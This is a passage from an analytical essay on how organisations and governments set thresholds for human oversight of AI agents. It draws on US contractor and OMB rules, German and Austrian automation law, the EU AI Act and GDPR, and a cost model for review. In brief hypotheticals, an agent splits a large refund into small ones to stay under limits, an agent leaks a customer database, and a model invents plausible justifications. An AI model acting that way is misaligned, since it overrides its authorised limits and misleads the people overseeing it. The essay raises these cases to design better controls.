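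Agencies therefore have to keep enough trained employees throughout the contract to evaluate the contractor's work and approve or reject it. They should also consider whether time pressure or working conditions would weaken that control. The office gives the example of guarding people in a volatile, high-risk place. If the responsible official cannot anticipate what may happen there, they cannot specify a range of acceptable conduct, and federal employees may have to do the job themselves. An organisation may have the same difficulty when it sends an AI agent to negotiate with strangers or work on unfamiliar computer systems.

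The duty to keep skilled staff is expensive. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes that view of human oversight to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. If the department applied the contractor rules to its AI, a shortage of reviewers would be a reason to hire people or take work back from the system, not to drop the review.

#### The letter today, and its use for AI

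The policy letter survived a major rewrite of federal purchasing rules in 2025. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7*, lists it among the requirements that the new text retains. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Inherently Governmental Functions* (2026) also still forbids contracts for inherently governmental functions. However, the letter is guidance to agencies, and nobody can enforce it in court.

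No government-wide policy appears to apply the letter to AI tools, but at least one part of the government uses its main concept. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a US Special Operations Command competition in which AI may summarise companies' proposals and highlight their strengths, weaknesses and risks. The command promises that its personnel will make every final judgment and that it will remain responsible for "all inherently governmental functions".

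The law firm objects that in many competitions the strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for the award. The policy letter would let a human contractor prepare a technical evaluation, so the objection is not decisive if an official can assess the AI's version. But the command does not save the tool's reports, so a losing company would struggle to find out whether an official had assessed them. In a January 2026 case, a bidder complained that AI had carried out an evaluation, then dropped the argument, apparently because it lacked information.

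### Germany's bar on automating discretion

In German law, an administrative act is a binding decision by a public authority in an individual case, such as a building permit or a fee notice. Since January 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue such an act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *§ 35a VwVfG*).

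An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, for example whether to order the demolition of a shed built without a permit. It has a margin of assessment when it judges whether a legal condition is met and courts review that judgment only to a limited extent. Examiners usually have such a margin when they decide whether an essay deserves a pass.

Permission to automate a decision must come from a statute, a regulation or a by-law, so an authority cannot approve its own automation through an internal instruction. One reason, according to Ludwigs and Velling (2023) in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, is that someone has to rewrite the software whenever the law changes, and lawmakers should choose where they will accept the delay. A company could copy this arrangement by giving the power to approve an agent's tasks to someone outside the department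 that wants to use the agent.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) finds only a few practical uses of section 35a, namely notices for the broadcasting fee and the registration of motor vehicles. It also points out that German law does not strongly restrict software that only supports an official's decision, although officials may stop using their discretion and accept whatever the software recommends. Section 35a has no equivalent of the American rule on pre-emption. An authority that may not automate a discretionary decision can still have software draft it and an official sign it.

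#### Tax and social security: does this case need a person?

German tax and social-security law instead lets authorities automate a decision without a further provision permitting it, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A tax return goes to an official if a risk-management system flags it under confidential criteria, the tax office picks it for a random check, or the taxpayer uses a designated part of the form to ask for individual treatment.

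In social security, a committee of the German parliament thought that discretion or a margin of assessment would always be a reason to involve an official. It also included cases where software cannot determine whether the facts satisfy the legal rule. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that this wording is easier to keep in line with technical progress. Section 35a mostly sorts kinds of decision in advance, whereas the tax rule allows one unusual return to be picked out from thousands of ordinary ones.

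The Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to take into account any relevant facts a person supplies that the automatic process would not pick up, which may mean passing the case to an official. Ludwigs and Velling mention that, in practice, authorities also pass whole categories of cases to officials, such as refusals of a benefit. Allianz does the same in Australia, where experienced claims handlers take over any claim that it might reject.

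#### The arguments over the bar

The parliamentary committee justified the bar by arguing that discretion requires an exercise of human will. Ludwigs and Velling see behind this a further concern that automatic systems cannot, at least so far, do justice to individual cases. Better software could answer that concern, but it would still lack a human will.

Some scholars in Germany once doubted that a machine could issue an administrative act, because they thought such an act required human will. Others replied that officials exercise that will when they decide to hand a procedure over to the machine. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that German law also treats some permits as granted if the authority fails to respond in time. Nobody decides such a case, so human will can hardly be essential to every official decision. A defender of the ban could still say that a person must choose between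 permissible outcomes, even if other decisions don't need one.

Ludwigs and Velling quote the legal scholar Stegmüller, who calls the bar a "massive brake" on digital government. Other scholars find it too narrow, because a decision can be difficult without being discretionary. In German legal theory, for instance, there is one correct answer to whether a project serves a "prevailing public interest", and a court can review that answer in full, but finding it may take more legal skill than many discretionary decisions. Ludwigs and Velling reject a wider reading of section 35a because neither its wording nor its history supports one, but they expect the safeguard for unusual cases to keep most of these difficult decisions with officials.

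Ludwigs and Velling also discuss cases where an authority has discretion in principle but only one lawful option in practice. Most of the scholars they cite would allow automation here. Ludwigs and Velling agree if internal guidelines or another general reason leave only one option. If the particular facts of a case leave only one, the software would have to recognise those facts, which they think it cannot do yet. They would also keep officials in charge where the law prescribes a normal outcome but allows exceptions, since someone has to check each case for features that call for one.

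An authority that automates a discretionary decision without permission acts unlawfully, and its decision may be void. But lawmakers can override this ban in a law on a specific subject, within constitutional limits. Ludwigs and Velling conclude that the ban serves only as a warning to lawmakers.

#### Bavaria and Austria

Some lawmakers have not heeded the warning. Bavaria left the bar out of its 2022 digital law. The law instead requires authorities to check their automatic systems regularly and offer people advice and hearings in non-digital form. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that Bavaria's parliament has since passed another law that expressly allows AI to make discretionary decisions. This newer law covers administrative procedures in general. Florian Herrmann, the minister who heads the state chancellery, named grants, procurement, the licensing of markets and simple building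 permits as the most sensible places to start.

Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a "blank cheque for AI" and wanted people to decide wherever experience and tact matter. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a flood of lawsuits that would move the bureaucracy into the courts. Herrmann replied that AI would base decisions on broader knowledge, and that officials also make decisions that fail in court. He addressed the quality of decisions but not the objection, which the far-right AfD also raised, that only people can weigh such matters.

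Austria is moving away from its general rule that a person must approve every decision an authority makes in an administrative procedure. Explanatory notes from the Austrian Parliament trace this requirement to section 18 of the procedure act. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the lower house voted in September to allow fully automated decisions, as well as benefits that people receive without applying. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, explains that authorities will be able to automate decisions with either fixed rules or AI. The responsible state secretary gave fee notices and general grants as examples. At the time of the vote, the law still needed the upper house's consent and official publication to take effect.

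Germany's federal government is also revising its procedure act. In June 2026 it aimed to put a bill to the cabinet by the end of the year (Bundesregierung, 2026). The interior ministry's draft would introduce deemed approval for companies, after three months according to *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026). More applications would then be approved without anyone deciding on them, whatever happens to section 35a.

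### Giving discretion to an expert

Section 35a keeps discretion away from machines, but another part of public law exists to delegate it to agencies. The US Congress gives broad powers to agencies that know far more about medicines or air pollution than its members do, and courts then have to supervise those agencies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to these arrangements for guidance on letting AI systems help govern AI. Agencies may drift from their original purpose, and outsiders may lack the knowledge to notice. Caputo sees the same two problems with advanced AI.

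Caputo draws five lessons. The first is that people can manage the balance between using an expert's abilities and keeping the expert on course. Too much interference wastes the expertise, and too little invites abuse. The second is to delegate only for specific, limited purposes. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. People might likewise keep control of critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI.

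Third, a court that cannot judge a technical decision can still review the procedure by checking whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification it made up later. Fourth, people affected by a rule should be able to comment on it, because they know things the agency does not and because the chance to comment makes the rule more legitimate. Finally, relying on someone more competent is not always a mistake.

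This would allow an AI company to delegate quite a lot. An AI system could research and propose the threshold at which a new model needs a comprehensive safety evaluation, and an accountable person could accept or reject the proposal. It could also decide where to send the limited staff who attack the company's models to find weaknesses. Caputo would have it explain its choices and ask for human approval of very large shifts. If access to computing power ever becomes essential to daily life, people may need procedural rights against whoever allocates it.

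Caputo's approach is considerably more permissive than section 35a, and probably than the American contractor rules. An intelligible principle guides an agency's choices but need not specify a range of acceptable decisions. The approach therefore depends heavily on the AI giving its true reasons, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost anything. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to verify those reasons by examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning, perhaps better than anyone can verify an official's reasons. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and leaves the rules for delegation to later work.

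### How far the comparison with contractors holds

The government can sue a contractor that breaks its contract and can debar a dishonest one, excluding it from future contracts. An AI agent has no money to pay damages and no future business to lose, so any sanction has to fall on the company that supplies it or the organisation that uses it.

Officials can also question a contractor's staff. Tillipman writes in *Abdicated Judgment* that an official can ask the people who evaluate bids for federal contracts to explain a rating or reconsider a conclusion that does not fit the published criteria. With a commercial AI tool, the official may lack both the technical ability and the contractual right to find out how it weighed a proposal. Tillipman imagines an understaffed official who reads an AI tool's fifty-page report, finds no apparent errors and adopts it. If a losing bidder sues, the official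 can recite the ratings but cannot explain the trade-off between quality and price.

On the other side, Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people. An insurer can give its AI agent the same claim a hundred times, changing one fact each time, to see which facts affect the result. It could not do that with a consultant, who would remember the earlier versions. Tillipman's complaint is partly about licence terms, and a buyer with enough bargaining power could insist on better ones.

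Buyers also tend to define a contractor's work more specifically than an AI agent's. According to Lawfare, even the private security firm Blackwater worked within relatively defined limits in Iraq, whereas governments typically buy AI to provide "intelligence" in general, which creates pressure to delegate more and more. The American discretion test requires someone to have written down a range of acceptable decisions. A contract for guards or accountants usually describes the job, but a licence for a general-purpose agent may not, in which case the organisation has to write the limits itself.

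Written limits also work poorly for unusual cases, as with the insurer's rule on repair crews. Suppose a city has discretion over hardship grants but adopts a guideline that approves every applicant with an income below €1,200 a month and refuses everyone else. Software that applies the guideline will refuse an applicant who earns €1,250 a month and spends €400 of it on medicine.

The German safeguard could protect this applicant if she mentions the medicine and the system passes her case to a person. The tax rule makes that easier by giving people a place on the form to ask for an official. Both depend on the applicant knowing her case is unusual. If the form covers only income, she may assume her medical bills do not count and leave them out, and the software will reject her application as it would any other above the limit.

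## Second view: the threshold should follow the expected harm

The city's software applied the guideline correctly when it refused the applicant with the medical bills. The decision required no discretion, so a threshold based on discretion would leave such refusals to software. People who hold the second view object that the applicant still cannot afford her medicine. They would set the threshold according to how likely an agent is to produce a bad outcome, how much damage that outcome would do, and whether anyone could undo it.

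A task can also involve a lot of discretion but little potential harm. A coding agent that redesigns a program on a test copy makes hundreds of real choices, but a developer who dislikes them can delete the copy. The agent that wires the treasurer's $2 million makes no more choices than the messenger in the overtime rules, yet one wrong digit could lose the money. A harm-based threshold would require a check on the transfer but not on the redesign.

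This view also accounts for human error. If claims handlers misread 4% of policies and an agent misreads 2%, reserving the task for handlers doubles the errors. Reviewers' time is also limited, and an employee who spends the morning approving $40 refunds has less time to review $4,000 ones.

A harm-based threshold also moves as agents improve, which was the objection to drawing the line at what machines cannot do. But improvement only makes errors less likely, and the harm from each error stays the same. A better model may wire money to the wrong account less often, but the company still loses $2 million each time.

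### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule puts this into numbers. Let p be the agent's error rate, L the loss from an error, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the organisation expects to lose p × L per decision. With review, it expects to lose (1 − d) × p × L through errors the reviewer misses, plus c for the reviewer's time. Review therefore pays when

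d × p × L > c

Suppose an agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and a review costs $3. Reviewing a $40 refund saves 0.5 × 0.02 × $40, or $0.40 on average, so the refund should go out unreviewed. Reviewing a $4,000 exception to the refund policy saves $40, so a person should look at it. Review breaks even at $300. On these figures, a $250 claim like Laura's would go through without review, whereas Allianz has an employee check every payment.

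If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%, the break-even point would rise to $3,000. It would rise to $1,500 if the error rate stayed at 2% but the reviewer caught only a tenth of the errors. In that case, following the rule would mean fewer reviews, although training the reviewer might be a better response.

The rule assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the reviewer of the $4,000 exceptions overturns 1% of the agent's correct decisions, and each of these mistakes also costs $4,000, the mistakes cost an average of about $39 per review. That leaves about $1 of the $40 saving, which doesn't cover the review's $3 cost.

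The threshold also depends heavily on whose losses L includes. If the agent wrongly pays a $40 refund, the company loses $40. If it wrongly refuses one, the customer loses $40 and the company may lose nothing, so a company that counts only its own losses may have no reason to review refusals. Governments have an interest in losses to other people, and both the United States and the European Union have specified which ones matter.

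### The harms US agencies must count

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies which uses of AI need extra safeguards. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these interests:

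- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified government information

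An earlier memo under President Joe Biden labeled "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI separately, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The new definition covers both kinds of effect but leaves out the probability of harm, so a benefits system that has never made an error is as "high-impact" as an unreliable one.

OMB also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, moving robots that could seriously injure someone, deciding on critical federal benefits, and translating a conversation that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who thinks one of these uses doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

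Agencies may still let AI make decisions labelled high-impact, but they must test the AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal. Agencies had a year to document these practices, and they must stop using AI that does not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

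OMB accepts that waiting for human approval can be dangerous. Its example is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and cannot practicably wait for someone to approve the action. The labour board in *Oakwood* counted deciding when an emergency exists as independent judgment, so a threshold based on discretion would tend to keep that decision with a person. A threshold based on harm can give the decision to the machine because the delay would hurt people.

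However, the memo's threshold does not depend only on harm, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If a US agency ran the hardship-grant program, the memo would not cover ordinary code that compared each income with the limit. An AI agent that read the form and applied the same limit would probably be high-impact, even though the applicant with the medical bills would lose the same grant in both cases.

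### The European list and its exemptions

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify under Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that only the uses the annex names within these areas are high-risk. For instance, the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so it would not cover a claim like Laura's for spoiled food.

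Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. But Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system if its task meets any one of four conditions. The draft guidelines illustrate where each one ends:

| Exempt task | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as more or less useful |
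| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Spotting anomalies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommending how to decide that case |

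None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

The company providing the system decides for itself whether an exemption applies. If one does, the Act requires no separate assessment of whether the system could cause serious harm. For example, visa software that only marks exact duplicates may be exempt, even though an officer could skip a document it marked by mistake and then refuse someone entry.

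The exemptions resemble the first view. Under the draft, software does not qualify for the procedural exemption if it makes a "value judgement" about relevant data, or for the preparatory exemption if it evaluates the particular case. European lawmakers chose the areas by their potential for harm, but within an area, a system can avoid the label largely by leaving the judgment to someone else.

AI agents may qualify for an exemption less easily than simpler software does. The European Commission would treat several AI systems as one, including agents that work through linked actions, if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. If a health insurer split its pricing among seven agents, as Allianz does with food claims, the agent that only retrieved documents would not be exempt unless its work was separable from the rest.

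General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers advertise them for almost anything. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. An employer that adapts an ordinary office agent to screen job applicants may take on the provider's legal duties, because it has changed the agent's intended purpose.

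The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the consultation closed on 23 July, after an extension, and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

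### Which features of a task call for oversight

These official lists identify serious effects but are of little help in comparing two tasks within the same office. The eleven task characteristics of Tomašev and colleagues are more useful for that, and most of them affect one of the four quantities in the review rule.

L depends on criticality, the severity of the consequences of failure, and on reversibility. If an agent wrongly flags a database entry, someone can remove the flag in a minute, but if it deletes the database, the company may lose its records. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on liability and authority for irreversible actions, such as executing a trade.

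Complexity, uncertainty and duration mostly affect p, because a long task in an unfamiliar setting gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Uncertainty also affects when a person should step in. An organisation can fix its checkpoints in advance if the environment is stable, but in an unpredictable one it needs agents that ask for help when problems arise.

Verifiability affects both d and c. A computer can check a mathematical proof cheaply and catch nearly every error, so it hardly matters who wrote the proof. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it requires either an agent with a strong record or expensive human oversight. Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting such a task into smaller parts until someone can verify each one. An insurer could split a disputed claim into the date of the storm, the terms of the policy and the value of the food, but it would still have to decide whether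 a power cut made by a repair crew counts as storm damage.

Subjective tasks are harder to fit into the rule. If a company asks an agent for a "compelling logo", there may be no fact about whether the result is wrong, so p has no clear meaning. A person has to state what they want and respond to several drafts. With an objective task, the organisation can specify in advance what counts as success.

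The remaining characteristics are contextuality, constraints, cost and resource requirements. Contextuality is how much background information a task needs and how sensitive that information is. An agent that needs a customer's medical history can expose it, so tasks that require little context are safer to give to a less trusted agent. Constraints are the legal, ethical and operational limits on how the agent does the work. Cost and resource requirements help determine whether delegation is worthwhile.

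Tomašev and colleagues also describe a floor below which elaborate controls cost more than the task is worth. Short, predictable tasks with little at stake can be delegated without them, just as the $40 refund can be issued without review. For critical tasks, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that it is cheaper to have a person do the work.

### Permission that depends on severity

An agent can solve a problem well and still do something it had no permission to do. An agent booking travel might find an excellent flight by following an out-of-date company policy. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions an organisation authorises in advance. An action belongs in the envelope only if the agent has understood the task, used acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and stayed within its authority.

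Their example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It must have the meeting's new start time and airline data less than 15 minutes old. It may act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin, if the new fare is at most $200 higher. Within those limits, it may hold a fare and draft a message but not buy the ticket. The agent must refer any change that involves an international trip or a visa risk to a person.

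Often an agent cannot be certain that all four conditions hold. Armesto and Kolb therefore let it act only when

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

where R is a score for how severe the action is and α is the required probability, which never falls as R rises. Suppose the agent is 98% sure of each condition and the conditions are independent. The probability that all four hold is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. That may be enough to hold a fare, which the agent can release later, but not enough to delete a customer's data.

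Armesto and Kolb do not say how quickly α should rise, but the review rule suggests an answer. If a reviewer costs $3 and catches half of the errors, review is worth paying for only when p × L exceeds $6. An agent would then need to be at least 85% sure before sending a $40 refund by itself, and at least 99.85% sure before granting a $4,000 exception.

A sequence of steps may be off limits even when each step is allowed. An employee may be allowed to draft payments and to approve them, but not to draft and approve the same one. An agent could also stay under the limit on each refund by splitting a $4,000 exception into a hundred $40 refunds. Armesto and Kolb add a separate condition for sequences, which covers cumulative risk and the separation of duties.

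Armesto and Kolb propose a conceptual framework and report no experiment. If the agent estimates the probability itself, actions that should have gone to a person will get through, because current models are overconfident. One useful check they suggest is to reword the instructions without changing their meaning and see whether the agent's permissions change.

### How long a record an agent needs

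An organisation that does not trust an agent's own estimate can measure how often the agent fails. Failure rates vary greatly by task, as they did for OpenAI's coding agents. Their lowest was 21%, for monitoring a model's training. If every failure did damage, even that rate would make a $3 review worthwhile when a failure would cost more than about $29.

That is too pessimistic, because when an agent admits it cannot finish a task, the main harm is lost time. Neither a success rate nor METR's time horizons distinguish this failure from a wrong answer that someone acts on, so an organisation needs to count the harmful errors in its own work.

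Whoever sets the threshold also needs to keep re-estimating the expected harm. OpenAI's agents improved so quickly during 2026 that permissions that were reasonable in spring could be too strict by autumn. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy should change over time. In their framework, whoever delegates a task keeps updating their estimate of the agent's chance of success while it works, and can take the task away if its performance drops.

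OMB allows US agencies to begin in a similar way. An agency can run a pilot without the full set of safeguards if the pilot is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. It must also let people opt out when possible. Once the pilot ends, the full requirements apply, including monitoring for changes in how the system behaves.

Statistics gives a rough idea of how long the record should be. If an agent makes no errors in n independent decisions, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. The agent needs an error rate below 15% to send $40 refunds alone, so about 20 correct refunds in a row would be enough. For the $4,000 exceptions, it needs an error rate below 0.15%, which takes about 2,000 correct decisions in a row. A company with ten such exceptions a day would need about 200 days to collect that record.

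By then the agent may be running on a different model. OMB warns that significant modifications, including changes to the setting in which an agency uses the AI, can make earlier evaluations misleading. For example, handling 2,000 exceptions for one shop does not show that an agent can handle them for a bank.

### Disasters that never appear in the record

For the most serious errors, no organisation can collect enough data to show that an agent is reliable. If a mistake would cost $10 million and a review still cost $3, the agent would need about five million correct decisions in a row before it could work alone. Supporters of a harm-based threshold do not see this as a problem, because they would keep the reviewer.

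The difficulty is greater when a task whose mistakes usually cause small losses can occasionally cause a severe one. Suppose the refund agent can also read the customer database, and in one refund out of 100,000 it sends the whole database to a stranger, causing a $10 million loss. That adds $100 to the expected loss from every refund, compared with $0.80 from ordinary mistakes. The company would see nothing unusual in its first few thousand refunds and would keep using $40 for L.

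A defender can reply that the company should limit the possible loss instead of estimating its probability. The company can deny the agent access to the database, cap each payment, or hold payments for a day so that someone can cancel them. Allianz's $500 limit, for example, bounds the loss from a single claim whatever the agents get wrong. I think limiting losses is the strongest part of this view, but it works only for losses that someone anticipated.

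### Failures that arrive together

An average error rate does not show how errors are spread over time. Suppose an agent sends 200 refunds a day and makes no mistakes for 49 days, but on the fiftieth a change in the price list makes every refund wrong. Its error rate over the 50 days is 2%, the same as before, but the company loses $8,000 in one day. By the end of day 49, the agent has sent 9,800 correct refunds, which would suggest an error rate below 0.03% if the decisions were independent. But they are not independent, because they all rely on the same price list.

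People make shared mistakes too, but twenty claims handlers at one company seldom all misread a clause in the same way at the same time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that delegating to too narrow a range of agents makes failures more correlated and can lead to cascading disruption. If several insurers used the same model, one misreading could affect even customers who had switched insurers to avoid it.

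The review rule can handle some of this if the company applies it to a day's refunds together. Checking ten random refunds before the daily batch goes out costs $30, or $1,500 over the 50 days. On the bad day, a reviewer who catches each error half the time has a 99.9% chance of noticing at least one, in which case the company keeps its $8,000. This assumes the reviewer's misses are independent, but a reviewer who uses the same faulty price list will approve all ten.

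### Harms without an agreed price

Expected harm is easier to calculate when the loss is financial. The interests on OMB's list include civil liberties, privacy and health, and the memo doesn't assign them dollar values or rank them. An official who had to put a dollar figure on a wrongly refused asylum claim could choose one that produced whatever threshold the agency wanted.

Supporters can answer that setting a threshold rarely requires putting an exact dollar value on the harm. If a review costs $3 and the error rate is 2%, the official only has to decide whether a wrong refusal does more than $300 of harm, and hardly anyone would deny that it does. Lists such as Annex III also save each organisation from doing the calculation, because lawmakers have already decided that certain effects are serious enough for extra safeguards.

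This answer works less well when review is expensive. If a proper review of an asylum file took a specialist several days and cost $3,000, the break-even point would be $300,000, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the harm of a wrong refusal is above or below that. They could also disagree about whether many small harms add up to one large one. Saving 10,000 applicants an hour each may outweigh one applicant's loss, but that applicant has little reason to accept the exchange.

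Some people will also want a person to decide even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. OMB recognises something like this by listing as a source of risk the use of AI where the people affected reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible. A supporter of the harm-based view could count the disappointed expectation as another loss and add it to L. The person whose claim is at stake may reply that they wanted someone to be accountable to them, which a larger L does not provide.

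## Third view: any task may be delegated if a person independently reviews the result

On the third view, an organisation can let agents work on any task, including repair-crew claims and $4,000 exceptions, as long as a person independently judges the result before it takes effect. An agent's draft of a refusal letter, for example, harms nobody until someone sends it. If a claims handler first studies the file and reaches the same conclusion, the customer has received a human decision, whoever did the earlier work. The organisation therefore needs a standard for reviews as its threshold, and doesn't have to sort its tasks by discretion or expected harm.

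Many professions already work this way. A trainee lawyer may research and draft an opinion, even on difficult questions, for a senior lawyer to sign. The arrangement saves time because checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. A handler might need an hour to find the one clause in a long policy that covers an unusual loss, but only a minute to read it once an agent has found it.

This view also addresses a weakness of the first. The agent may weigh any number of alternatives, so the organisation still benefits from the agent's abilities. But an employee who approves a recommendation within seconds has not reviewed it, so the delegation fails the test. Nemo passes if the Allianz employee opens Laura's policy and the weather records before paying, but not if they read only the audit agent's summary.

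### The US hiring memo and the "principal basis" of a decision

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has worked out such a standard in detail. In a memo of 27 August 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor advises agencies to adopt AI throughout recruitment. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, by OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, explains that agencies had been "overly cautious" because they assumed that every use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and the government's target is 80.

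The memo depends on the phrase "principal basis" in OMB's definition of high-impact AI. FedScoop's *OPM wants more AI use in federal hiring* notes that OMB presumes screening job applicants is high-impact, but that an agency doesn't have to follow OMB's minimum safeguards if it documents why the AI's output is not a principal basis for its decisions. Agencies therefore have a good reason to describe their reviews as thorough.

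Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". An agency has to identify what in fact justifies a decision, regardless of who signs it. Suppose an AI tool reports that an applicant lacks the required year of accounting experience. If an official reads her résumé, counts only eight months and rejects her, the résumé and the official's reading of it justify the decision. If the official rejects her because the tool flagged her, the tool's output is the principal basis, even though the outcome and the signature are the same.

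A review counts as independent only if the official examines the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the work. Kupor says that human oversight takes a use out of the high-impact category only when the justification comes from the official's own judgment.

#### Announcements, résumés and scores

Kupor applies the standard to common uses of AI in hiring and asks for more evidence as the AI's output comes closer to deciding one person's application:

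| Use of AI | What the official must do | When it is high-impact despite a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a job announcement | Check and revise the draft against the rules on job classification and qualifications, then adopt it | The official adopts the draft without a substantive, documented review |
| Screening résumés for minimum qualifications | Review the whole application and justify the result from the source documents | Officials ratify the output without reviewing those documents |
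| Scoring or ranking candidates | Confirm that each score follows from the adopted scoring plan and the candidate's own answers | Nobody can trace or review how the tool arrived at the score |

A poor draft of a job announcement usually matters less than a poor screening decision because the announcement does not reject anyone. Interview questions and scoring plans need more care because they determine how officials assess every applicant. An agency must check them against the duties of the job before using them, and document that it did.

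When AI screens résumés, it must identify the documents behind each finding, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must also establish the tool's accuracy by checking samples of its findings, especially those that would eliminate an applicant. If the AI recommends rejecting someone, the official's explanation must cite specific evidence from the application, and the file must record the official's own conclusion. If the official repeats the AI's reasons without checking them, the use counts as high-impact.

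Kupor's treatment of scores is harder to apply. The official may review "in summary form" how the tool derived a score and then confirm that the scoring plan yields that score. This works for a plan that gives two points for each year of experience. But if the plan gives up to five points for leadership, the official can confirm a four only by reading the candidate's answer and scoring it again.

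The memo gives OPM's interpretation of OMB's policy, and rejected applicants cannot enforce it in court. It also differs from the EU's AI Act, under which adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. Under Kupor's reading, a sufficiently independent review can make the same résumé tool an ordinary one.

### European law on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right against solely automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the article applies when there is a decision, it is based only on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The court treats the article as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person never complains.

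The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. European law therefore allows some serious decisions to take effect before anyone reviews them, which supporters of the third view would not accept.

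Involving a person in a decision can also take it outside Article 22. European regulators' guidelines, which Zwenneblog (2022) quotes in Dutch, treat a decision as not solely automated if a person assesses the process and considers other factors in the final decision. The person's involvement cannot be merely symbolic. Two sets of court rulings in 2023 made that standard more concrete.

#### SCHUFA: a score can already be a decision

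*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose how it weighted the factors, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

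The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. If it were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it properly because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

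Calling an agent's output preparation therefore doesn't always make it harmless. The ruling could limit German authorities' use of software to draft discretionary decisions for officials to sign. Similarly, US agencies must stop contractors from pre-empting an official's decision.

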